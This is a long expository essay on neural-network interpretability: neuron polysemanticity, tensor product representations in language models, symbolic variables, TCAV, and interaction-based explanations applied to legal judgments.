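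Cammarata explains many apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the combination, but someone who saw only the label "do-it-yourself projects" would not expect the neuron to respond to other words containing "iy". The V-shape neuron raises a similar problem. It may have a single meaning, but a person correcting a mistake about cats thinks in terms of cats, and changing this neuron could also affect how the network recognises cars.

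### Testing the claim

In November, Cammarata's colleagues published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights. Its layers contain many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, which were also the easiest to describe.

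Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could pick out the passages that activate the neuron with 95% accuracy, although the other passages were random and so easy to rule out. In a harder test, the researchers replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones a model simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the reparable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore capture much of what these neurons do when strongly active, though Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

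Their sparsity figures come from one model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), counted the neurons per token that each of 23 open models needed when loss could rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, single-network models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6. For the model that Goodfire tested, the share rose from about 8% to 18% when the count included an always-active expert that the original test had left untouched.

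The reply also suggests that routers make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The same may not hold for Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

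Nobody could read 286,000 labels to check one word of output, but a particular answer may depend on far fewer neurons than the 286,000 needed to preserve the model's predictions in general. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons were as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and introduced a method for tracing outputs back through them. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

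Neurons are easier to interpret in some networks than in others. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network older than InceptionV1, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that later architectures are cleaner, but it rules out the claim that neurons are easy to interpret in neural networks generally. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects some of Goodfire's methods to transfer to the leading laboratories' unpublished models but points out that outsiders cannot check.

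Other researchers doubt that the finding changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but it did not significantly change his views. Cammarata also says that the work is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how important combinations of neurons are.

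Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the hidden states that pass between layers but not in the neurons, because it is much more necessary in the hidden states and having it in both places would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, people could name neurons directly but would still need something like a sparse autoencoder to read the information passing between layers.

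## Representing relations between concepts

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three concepts but describe different events. If a network represented each sentence by adding up one direction per concept, both would have the same hidden state, and no later layer could recover which animal is chasing the other. Order also matters in arithmetic and logic, since 4 − 7 does not equal 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" is not equivalent to "if Q, then P".

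A sentence has roles, such as subject and object, and fillers that occupy them, such as "cats" and "dogs". Binding means recording which filler occupies which role, and unbinding means reading out the filler of a given role. Cognitive scientists call the problem of how to represent these pairings the binding problem.

A network could bind nouns to roles by using a separate direction for each pair, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". With 10,000 nouns and ten roles, it would need 100,000 directions. It would also have no single symbol for "cats" that keeps its meaning wherever it occurs, so whatever it learned about cats as subjects would not carry over to cats as objects.

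### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were not an adequate model of the mind. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", a property called systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts that combine by rule, as words do in sentences. A network that had learned only associations might handle one of the two sentences but not the other.

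The argument also requires a symbol to be the same each time it occurs. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, repeat one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples. "Turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" together imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "rabbits" is the same symbol in both premises and not just a similar one.

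Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system. *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma this created for their opponents. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are an inadequate theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they are not an alternative to one. Someone who wants to correct a network's knowledge does not face this dilemma, because they would welcome a network that implements symbols.

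Researchers proposed many models in reply, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) argued that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Paul Smolensky replied with the tensor product representation, published in full in 1990.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky's scheme gives each filler (such as "cats") one vector and each role (such as subject) another, and binds them by multiplying every entry of the filler by every entry of the role. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Binding "cats" to the subject role then gives a grid with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). The representation of the sentence is the sum of the grids for all its filler-role pairs. The example leaves out the verb, which is the same whether cats or dogs are the subject.

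| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject grid | (1, 1) and (2, 2) | (3, 3) and (1, 1) |
| Object grid | (3, −3) and (1, −1) | (1, −1) and (2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2) and (3, 1) | (4, 2) and (3, −1) |

The two sums differ, whereas adding the fillers alone would give (4, 3) for both sentences. The first column of each grid is this plain sum. The second column is (−2, 1) for one sentence and (2, −1) for the other, and this difference in sign encodes who is chasing whom.

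Multiplying each row by the matching entries of the subject role, then adding the products within the row, gives twice the subject of "cats chase dogs". The row (4, −2) gives 4×1 − 2×1 = 2, and the row (3, 1) gives 3×1 + 1×1 = 4. Half of (2, 4) is (1, 2), which is "cats". The same steps turn the other grid into (6, 2), half of which is (3, 1), or "dogs". The object contributes nothing because the two roles multiply to 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0, and the result is halved because the subject role multiplied by itself is 2.

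Unbinding can be exact even when roles don't cancel this neatly, as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors with two entries allow only two such roles, so adding a third role for the verb would require vectors with three entries.

A network could also unroll the grid into a list, then stretch and rotate it. No single number would then mean anything to a person, but the structure would survive, and later layers could still read it. With **f** for fillers, **r** for roles and ⊗ for the multiplication above, the general form is

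**e** = *W*(Σ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ) + **b**

where the matrix *W* does the stretching and rotating and **b** shifts the result.

### Replacing a network's encoding with a formula

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks learn tensor products without being designed to use them.

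Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a trained network that encodes its input as a vector and produces its output from that vector. The researchers choose the fillers and roles in each input. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and **b** to bring the formula's result as close as possible to the network's encoding. Finally, they replace that encoding with the formula's result and count how often the rest of the network still gives the right output. The formula is simple enough that many reasonable encodings would not fit it.

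The team first tried this on four kinds of small network, including transformers and recurrent networks, the latter of which read one letter at a time. The networks copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. (Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and the end.) Each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, so the M in "Q M Z C" is second from the left and third from the right. After the replacement, average accuracy was above 99% for eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3% for the other.

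Other choices of role did worse than positions. When every letter had the same role, which reduces the formula to a plain sum, the networks usually gave wrong answers. Roles that named a letter's two neighbours also did worse, although there were 729 of them and only 21 positions, so the good results don't come merely from having more numbers to adjust. The plain sum worked reasonably well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the input order is irrelevant. This suggests that networks bind letters to positions mainly when the task requires it.

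### From lists of letters to language models

McCoy and colleagues used the language model's hidden state at the full stop as the encoding of the whole sentence, because the model has processed every word by then. No hidden state is obviously the right one to use. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that hidden state, and then gave the decoder the formula's vector instead.

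The experiments used seven open models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. On sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right with either vector. On lists of three to five nouns, the formula did about as well as the real hidden states.

The decoder often reconstructed more complex sentences better from the formula's output than from the hidden states the formula approximates. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real hidden states and 96% from the formula's output. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the hidden states follow the tensor product structure imprecisely, and that the formula reproduces it without the noise. The formula had an advantage because the researchers supplied it with the correct words and positions. But the decoder had trained only on real hidden states, so it must have learned to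 rely on something in them that the formula also captures.

Like a probe, this decoder shows only what can be decoded. The team therefore ran a stricter test based on the answers of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. In each problem, the researchers replaced the hidden states at every layer for all the input tokens that varied between problems, then let GPT-OSS answer from the replacements.

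The best roles described a token's place in the problem, such as "adjective of the object". The formula treated each hidden state as containing the current token and every earlier one. With these roles, accuracy on every task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's normal accuracy, which was 76% for syllogisms, 94% for passives and above 96% for the rest. A formula with only the current token in each hidden state did worse, which suggests that a single hidden state holds several bound pairs.

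### Pairs that the formula had not seen

With enough dimensions, the formula can fit closely by learning an unrelated vector for every pair. To test whether it had done this, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out of its training, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on inputs that contained them.

If the network stored its pairs as unrelated units, the formula would not give the vector for an unseen pair. The best strategy would be to guess which leftover filler belongs in which empty position. With *n* unseen pairs, a guess would get them all right with probability 1/*n*!, which is 50% for two pairs and 0.8% for five.

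The formula clearly beat this baseline in almost every case. The exceptions were in the standard transformers that interleaved letters and in GPT-OSS on arithmetic, the task where the formula fitted least well. In the runs that the team used to tune the method, with two unseen pairs per problem, accuracy was 43% on arithmetic, 94% on syllogisms and 100% on the other four tasks. For three of the other language models, it was 86–90% with five unseen pairs, but all three scores were 0% without a penalty on unnecessary dimensions in the formula.

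This is good evidence that the networks reuse one vector for a filler across roles. It doesn't show that they can handle combinations missing from their own training, because the networks were trained on these pairs and only the formula was fitted without them. Networks often fail on combinations they weren't trained on. In one earlier study, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn orderly representations only for the combinations in its training data. If so, it would still lack the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

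### Moving "clever" from one noun to another

If a representation is a sum of bound pairs, a person can edit it by subtracting one pair and adding another. Suppose "birds" is (0, 1), so that "birds" as subject is (0, 0) and (1, 1). To replace "cats" with "birds" in "cats chase dogs", a person subtracts the grid for "cats" as subject and adds the grid for "birds" as subject, which gives (3, −3) and (2, 0). Unbinding the subject now gives "birds", and unbinding the object still gives "dogs".

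McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS in this way while it worked on the six tasks. For the sentence "The spy helped the clever poet", they subtracted "clever" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. The edit succeeded if the model answered as though the sentence had been "The clever spy helped the poet". Across 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, the average success rate was 90.3%. The table gives a selection.

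| Task | Edit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Change a number, such as the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to 8 | 98% |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 98% |
| Python | Call a different function | 95% |
| Python | Move a letter from one list to another | 95% |
| Present tense | Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98% |
| Present tense | Move a phrase such as "near the actor" in the same way | 89% |
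| Present tense | Move a clause such as "who helped the doctor" in the same way | 96% |

Such an edit might change only a word's position in the sentence, not its grammatical role. To check, the team used pairs of edits that move an adjective by the same number of words but between different roles. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from fifth to eighth place attaches it to the object of the verb, "librarian". In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move detaches it from the object, "tutor".

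If only word order mattered, the two edits would be interchangeable. Edits applied to the right kind of sentence succeeded 94–100% of the time. Swapped edits succeeded 0–7% of the time on sentences with phrases like "behind the tutor" and 0–61% of the time on sentences with "who" clauses, so the edits seem to depend partly on word order in sentences with "who" clauses.

Replacing a word worked nearly as well when the team edited only that word's hidden states. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well under the same restriction, which suggests that information about structure is spread over the hidden states of other tokens. Correcting who did what to whom would require editing all of these states.

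### What the researchers have to supply

DISCOVER tests roles that someone has already proposed. The researchers could propose roles for the six tasks because a short program could solve each one, so they knew what structure to look for. Ordinary conversation has no ready-made set of roles to test. An earlier version of the method learned its own roles, but only on small recurrent networks.

A formula can also fit a network well when the network doesn't use everything in it. For example, a formula with positions counted from both ends would fit a network that counts only from the left. A good fit doesn't identify the exact method of binding either, because several rival schemes are special cases of the same formula. McCoy and colleagues do not claim to explain how the layers compute these representations.

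The fillers in these experiments were also words, numbers and symbols from the prompt, so the results are about how a model represents the prompt, not how it stores facts in its weights.

### Variables inside a language model

In algebra, a variable such as *x* can stand for anything. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for similar variables in Llama 3 70B. Each prompt gave two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made from random words, followed by an incomplete third. In an ABA prompt, for instance, "lamp fish lamp" and "door rain door" might be followed by "cup moss", which the model should continue with "cup". The model was right 95% of the time.

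Yang and colleagues traced the model's answer to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the last word of each example with the earlier words in that example and mark it as variable A or B. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers predict which variable comes next. Retrieval heads in the later layers then find the word that this variable stands for in the unfinished example.

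To test this account, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which the same word was an A in one and a B in the other. Copying the outputs of abstraction or induction heads from one prompt to the other shifted the model towards the answer that fitted the other pattern. Switching off the most important heads in any group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers did so only when almost all the heads in the model were off.

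The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contained traces of the particular words. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, these A's are very similar but not the same symbol. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is identical.

In a follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the same patterns to find out when variables form. At the last word of the example, they subtracted the average vector for an A and added the one for a B, or did the reverse, and counted how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. The network never switched with a vocabulary of 50 words, switched 5% of the time with 100 words, and almost always switched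 with 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate for 100 words from 5% to 95%. Plain networks with no attention heads also switched every time when the vocabulary was large, so the variety of the training data mattered more than the network's design.

When every word in training appeared only as an A or only as a B, the switch almost never worked. The networks still solved nearly all new problems of the same kind, so their accuracy did not show the difference. They could succeed by memorising which words were A's. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed, but those with larger vocabularies did not.

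These networks had the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues found, but not the induction or retrieval heads. Instead, they applied the pattern by gradually rotating the hidden state. If variety has the same effect in large models, a model could handle some subjects with variables and others by memorised association, and a person would have to check which it was using before trying to correct it.

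### Criteria for having a concept

Lovering and Pavlick turned Fodor's later criteria for concepts into four tests for neural networks. They used pictures in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined a layout, a shape and a type of edge. For example, a "dax" was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges.

The first test is whether the networks' labels follow the features that define the classes, and the networks labelled about 98% of the pictures correctly. The second test is whether a detector for a concept such as "horizontal" also works on classes it was not trained on. The detectors performed well above chance, and improved when trained on more classes. The third test is whether researchers can remove one concept without damaging the others, and they largely could.

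All the networks failed the last test, which measures whether the labels depend on the concepts. After Lovering and Pavlick removed the layout information, the detectors could no longer find it, yet the networks could still tell apart classes that differed only in layout. The networks may have represented "dax" as a separate unit, alongside "oval" and "horizontal", and used only that unit to choose the label. Or the removal may have been incomplete, because it deleted only one direction at a time and could not remove information stored in more complicated ways.

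The classes were simple combinations, so these tests did not cover relations in which order matters. The edits to GPT-OSS did cover them, and changed the model's answers as predicted. These results provide some of the causal evidence that was missing in 2022, though they come from a different kind of network and involve words in a prompt rather than visual concepts.

### Symbols in the mechanism or in the problem

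A system can behave according to a rule without representing that rule internally. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) borrows an example from the vision scientist David Marr. Aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers and muscles explain how. Similarly, grammar and logic may describe the problem a network has to solve without describing how the network solves it.

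Some researchers argue that behaviour once taken as evidence for symbols in the mind no longer shows that the mechanism behind it is symbolic, in people or in machines. This behaviour includes combining familiar ideas in new ways and learning from a few examples, which neural networks now do too. Even for the early model GPT-2, about 67% of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. The networks learned from language, code and mathematics, all of which have symbolic rules, so it isn't surprising that they approximate those rules.

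Some failures also fit this view better than they fit a symbolic mechanism. A misspelling or a change in capitalization can make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request. Knowledge of the world distorts how both people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid.

Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism uses symbols, but say that showing it does would take new kinds of evidence, including evidence from inside networks. Later experiments by two of them, McCoy and Webb, provide some of this evidence. The experiments on GPT-OSS are stronger evidence than behaviour alone, because the researchers changed the model's internal states and correctly predicted its answers. But any network that solves those tasks has to represent who did what in some way. It is more informative that the formula can use one filler vector and one role vector to predict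 a pair that was not used to fit it, because a description of the problem alone would not imply this.

McCoy and colleagues take a middle position they call limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988. It holds that networks come close to being symbol systems without fully becoming them. They cite as evidence the edits that failed and the noisy hidden states at full stops. The departures from exact symbols may be noise, or they may help a model with the parts of language that don't divide into neat units. If they help, a model rebuilt from exact symbols might be easier to correct but worse at understanding ordinary language.

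## Diagnosing a model's error in terms of concepts

A diagnosis in terms of concepts should identify the concept that produced the wrong output, measure how much it contributed, and show whether removing or correcting it would change the result. A concept bottleneck provides all three for the cardinal with the flattened crest. The low "crest" score moves the comparison 4 points towards the tanager, which is ahead by only 1, so correcting the score changes the answer.

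Testing whether a concept decided the output requires removing the concept and running the model again, because the size of its contribution does not show this by itself. For example, if a wrong answer leads by 5 points and a concept supplies 2 of them, the answer stays wrong without that concept. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works, notes that removing part of a network tests cause and effect directly, unlike measuring the network's response to a tiny change.

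Models that add up named concepts give each concept's contribution directly. Most networks have no layer of named concepts, so researchers have developed ways to diagnose their errors from outside.

### Testing a concept that the user supplies

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, for example, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the network's hidden states, which gives a direction for "striped". Post-hoc concept bottlenecks later used the same method to find concept directions.

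TCAV then measures how the zebra logit changes with a tiny step in that direction. Suppose the hidden state has two entries and the direction for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra photograph, the logit rises at a rate of 2 as the first entry increases and falls at a rate of 1 as the second increases. The sensitivity to stripes is 2×0.6 − 1×0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so a small step toward "striped" would raise the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. If 80 out of 100 have one, the score is 0.8.

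Any two sets of pictures will produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this check eliminated "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

The researchers also tested TCAV in a case where the answer was known. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. All the networks recognised cabs mainly from the photograph, but their reliance on the photograph for cucumbers varied. The TCAV scores closely matched both results. Fifty people judged two of these networks from heat maps of the pixels that mattered most. They correctly identified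 whether the photograph or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and they felt very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

A medical example comes closer to diagnosing an error. A network graded retinal damage from diabetes on a scale from 0 to 4, and often gave grade 2 to eyes that should have been grade 1. TCAV showed that the network's score for grade 1 was sensitive to a type of lesion that doctors associate with a higher grade. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted wanted to tell the model to give this lesion less importance for grade 1. The lesion is a plausible explanation for the error, but the experiment did not test whether reducing its importance would correct the grades. It might not, since editing relevant concepts worked no better than editing random ones in Basu and colleagues' medical cases.

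The TCAV score also does not measure how much a concept contributes. It uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.4 affects the score as much as one of 40. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the sizes of the sensitivities instead. Neither version shows what would happen if the concept were absent, because both rely on tiny changes to the model's activations.

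A direction may also encode more than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first, perhaps because the direction encodes suits as well as chief executives. TCAV's most serious limit for diagnosis is that it tests only the concepts a user thinks of.

### Interactions between words

Quanshi Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University instead hide parts of the input, such as words or image regions, and record how the output changes. Users do not have to propose any concepts, but someone has to decide how to divide the input into parts.

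Suppose a model scores how positive a review is. It gives 0 when both words of "not good" are hidden, 0 for "not" alone, 2 for "good" alone and −1 for both. Adding the separate effects of the two words would predict 2, so the combination must account for a further −3. In general, the interaction of a set of inputs *S* is

*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*), summed over all subsets *T* of *S*

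where *v*(*T*) is the output when only the inputs in *T* are visible, and |*S*| and |*T*| are the numbers of inputs in each set. The signs alternate so that the formula subtracts whatever smaller combinations already explain. For "not good" it gives −1 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −3. Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi, who used it in 1963 to describe what a group of players achieves beyond its smaller subgroups.

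| Words visible | Output | How the interactions add up |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "Not" | 0 | 0 |
| "Good" | 2 | 2 |
| "Not good" | −1 | 0 + 2 − 3 |

An interaction works like a logical AND, because it contributes to the output only if all its inputs are visible. A matching theorem states that the output for any visible set *S* equals the output with everything hidden plus the sum of the interactions of all non-empty subsets of *S*. For a sentence of ten words, the interactions therefore exactly reproduce the outputs for all 1,024 ways of hiding words.

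This exactness is not evidence that a network uses the interactions, because the theorem holds for any function, including a network with random weights. It holds because each interaction is defined as whatever the smaller ones leave over. Steerling-8B's sum is likewise exact whatever its concepts mean. Li and Zhang (2023) themselves consider, in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, that the interactions might be only "a mathematical game without clear meanings".

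### Evidence that the interactions reflect learning

Li and Zhang reasoned that real concepts should be few, recur across examples and networks, and push the output in a consistent direction. They tested this on small networks that classified things like handwritten digits, faces with glasses and three-dimensional shapes. Only about 20–80 interactions per input were at least 5% as strong as the strongest one.

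A list of 30–100 interactions per category usually covered at least 60–80% of the strong interactions in each example. When two networks learned the same task, 50–95% of one network's strong interactions were also strong in the other, with the highest overlap among the strongest interactions. For random sets of the same size, the overlap was under 5%. An interaction that recurred within a category usually pushed the output in the same direction over 80% of the time.

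Recurrence and consistency fell when Li and Zhang gave some training examples random labels or added noise to the inputs. That is good evidence that the interactions reflect something the networks learned, since the formula was the same in every case.

The results were less useful for diagnosis when a network had learned a shortcut. Li and Zhang coloured all the birds in one dataset blue and all the backgrounds red, so that colour alone gave the answer. The resulting networks relied less on combinations of image regions. The interactions therefore showed that the networks had become simpler, but because an interaction identifies only regions of an image, a person would still have to work out which property of those regions, such as their blue colour, mattered.

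In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) proved that a few interactions suffice under three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than a fixed number of inputs.
- On average, the output rises as more of the input becomes visible.
- Hiding inputs does not reduce the output too steeply. If the average output with *m* inputs visible is *u*, then with a smaller number *m′* visible it must be at least (*m′*/*m*)^*p* × *u*, for some constant *p*.

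The number of strong interactions then grows roughly as a power of the number of inputs, whereas it could otherwise double with each added input. The bound is much weaker if positive and negative interactions nearly cancel.

The second condition held for 85–90% of the inputs to three language models, tested on 1,000 passages with ten words selected from each, and *p* was around 0.9–1.5. The models averaged 29, 51 and 30 strong interactions per input, compared with calculated upper limits of 198, 293 and 184. The first condition was barely restrictive here, because the researchers set the maximum at nine of the ten words.

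Some tasks break the theorem's conditions, such as deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. A network needs every digit to do this, and the interactions may not be sparse. Ren and colleagues conclude that sparse interactions come from the task, not from the network's architecture or from sparse weights or hidden states. The theorem therefore supports a claim about how a model responds to partly hidden inputs, which is weaker than a claim about symbols inside it.

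### Concepts, or a description of behaviour?

Some interactions look like concepts. Li and Zhang give the example of "green hand", which means "beginner" and depends on both words for that meaning. But Madsen and colleagues' definition requires a concept to have a variable inside the model, and an interaction has none. Researchers calculate interactions from inputs and outputs alone, so two networks that gave the same outputs for every masked input would have identical interactions, even if one computed with symbols and the other looked its answers up in a table.

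The same behaviour can also have several descriptions. Suppose a model gives a score of 2 for "good", for "great", and for both together. The formula assigns 2 to each word and −2 to the pair, as though the words conflicted. A person would more naturally say that either word is enough. *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study by the same group, adds OR interactions to allow for such cases. It divides the output into an AND part and an OR part, and searches for the division that minimises the interactions' total strength. Every division matches the model's outputs exactly, so the match cannot show which description is right.

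The interaction also depends on what replaces a hidden input. Suppose the placeholder for "good" leads the model to score "not" followed by a blank as mildly negative, at −1 instead of 0. The effect of "not" becomes −1 and the interaction becomes −1 + 1 − 2 + 0 = −2. The model and the full sentence are unchanged, but a third of the original interaction is now attributed to "not".

As placeholders, Li and Zhang used each input's average value for most images and for tables of data, black for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for three-dimensional shapes. The legal study used trained placeholders. Ordinary training does not include such substitutions, so they can fail Madsen and colleagues' validity condition. Ren and colleagues also cite work by the group that chose placeholders according to how sparse they made the interactions. If researchers select both the placeholders and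 the AND-OR division to keep the explanation short, its shortness is weaker evidence that the network uses few patterns.

Li and Zhang, like Ren and colleagues, say it is still hard to call interactions the essential or ultimate explanation of a network. Interactions can still help diagnose an error, because a person can use them to identify the words that mattered, measure their joint effect and predict the result of hiding them. They do not locate anything inside the network that a person could edit.

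### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Chen and colleagues used interactions to examine how four language models, two of them specialised in law, reached legal judgments. For each case, two senior legal experts chose ten informative phrases. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then labelled each phrase as relevant to the judgment, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases included those describing the actions of someone other than the person being judged. The researchers counted an AND interaction as reliable if it contained at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. They divided the effect of each OR interaction equally among its phrases and counted the relevant phrases' share as reliable.

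In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM, a legal model with 7 billion weights, correctly chose "Assault" for Andy, but Bob's actions also affected its score. The table lists some of the phrases that individually affected the score.

| Phrase | Whose action it describes | Effect on the score for Andy's assault |
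|---|---|---|
| "Slightly injured" | Andy's | +0.47 |
| "Bit" | Andy's | +0.33 |
| "With a shovel" | Bob's | +0.93 |
| "Injuring" | Bob's | +0.19 |
| "Death" | Bob's | −1.04 |

Reliable interactions made up 41.5% of the total strength. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model associates weapons and other sensitive words with verdicts without identifying who did what. The share was 44.5% for a second legal model on the same case. The researchers report that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the judgment across 100 cases from each of five collections.

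However, this percentage doesn't account for whether each effect is positive or negative. The three effects from Bob's actions in the table add up to only +0.08, because "death" nearly cancels the other two. More than 60% of the strength of all interactions cancelled out. Many improper influences may therefore have little combined effect on a verdict. A more direct test is to hide Bob's actions and see whether the model still chooses "Assault".

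In another case, a direct test exposed a fault that the reliable share did not reveal. Two men robbed Andy, whose occupation should not have affected whether the crime was robbery. SaulLM answered "Robbery" when Andy was a judge, lawyer or police officer, but not when he was a programmer, and it answered "Not mentioned" when he was a volunteer. Yet the reliable share was above 80% for both the judge and the volunteer.

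One reason is that an interaction can count as reliable even if it includes an irrelevant phrase. The combination of Andy's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" had an effect of 0.22 for the judge and 0.06 for the volunteer. Chen and colleagues cite this change as an example of the bias, but their definition counts the interaction as reliable because "belongings" is relevant to robbery. Replacing one word and checking the verdict gave a clearer diagnosis than the overall score.

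The finding that over half of the interactions were unsound also depends on how the researchers prepared the cases. In an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), they condensed the cases to their most informative words and inserted irrelevant details to expose flaws. That version explained only judgments that the model got right. The results are good evidence that correct verdicts can rest partly on improper grounds, but they do not show how often those grounds cause wrong verdicts.

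### Finding a fault that nobody suspected

In the legal study, experts decided in advance which phrases should not matter. Zhang and Zhu describe a more systematic version for image networks. People state how attributes ought to be related, for example that lipstick goes with heavy makeup but is unrelated to black hair. A program then works out how the network relates the same attributes and reports any conflicts. This can reveal a fault that nobody suspected, but only if it involves attributes that people specified.

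In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the cause of a model's error is missing from the list of concepts. They trained networks on images in which one class always had a misleading signal, such as a hospital's tag on every X-ray of a child's hand from before puberty, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

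When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only the medically relevant concepts, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound networks. Heat maps also had the opposite problem, often highlighting the tag in networks that did not rely on it.

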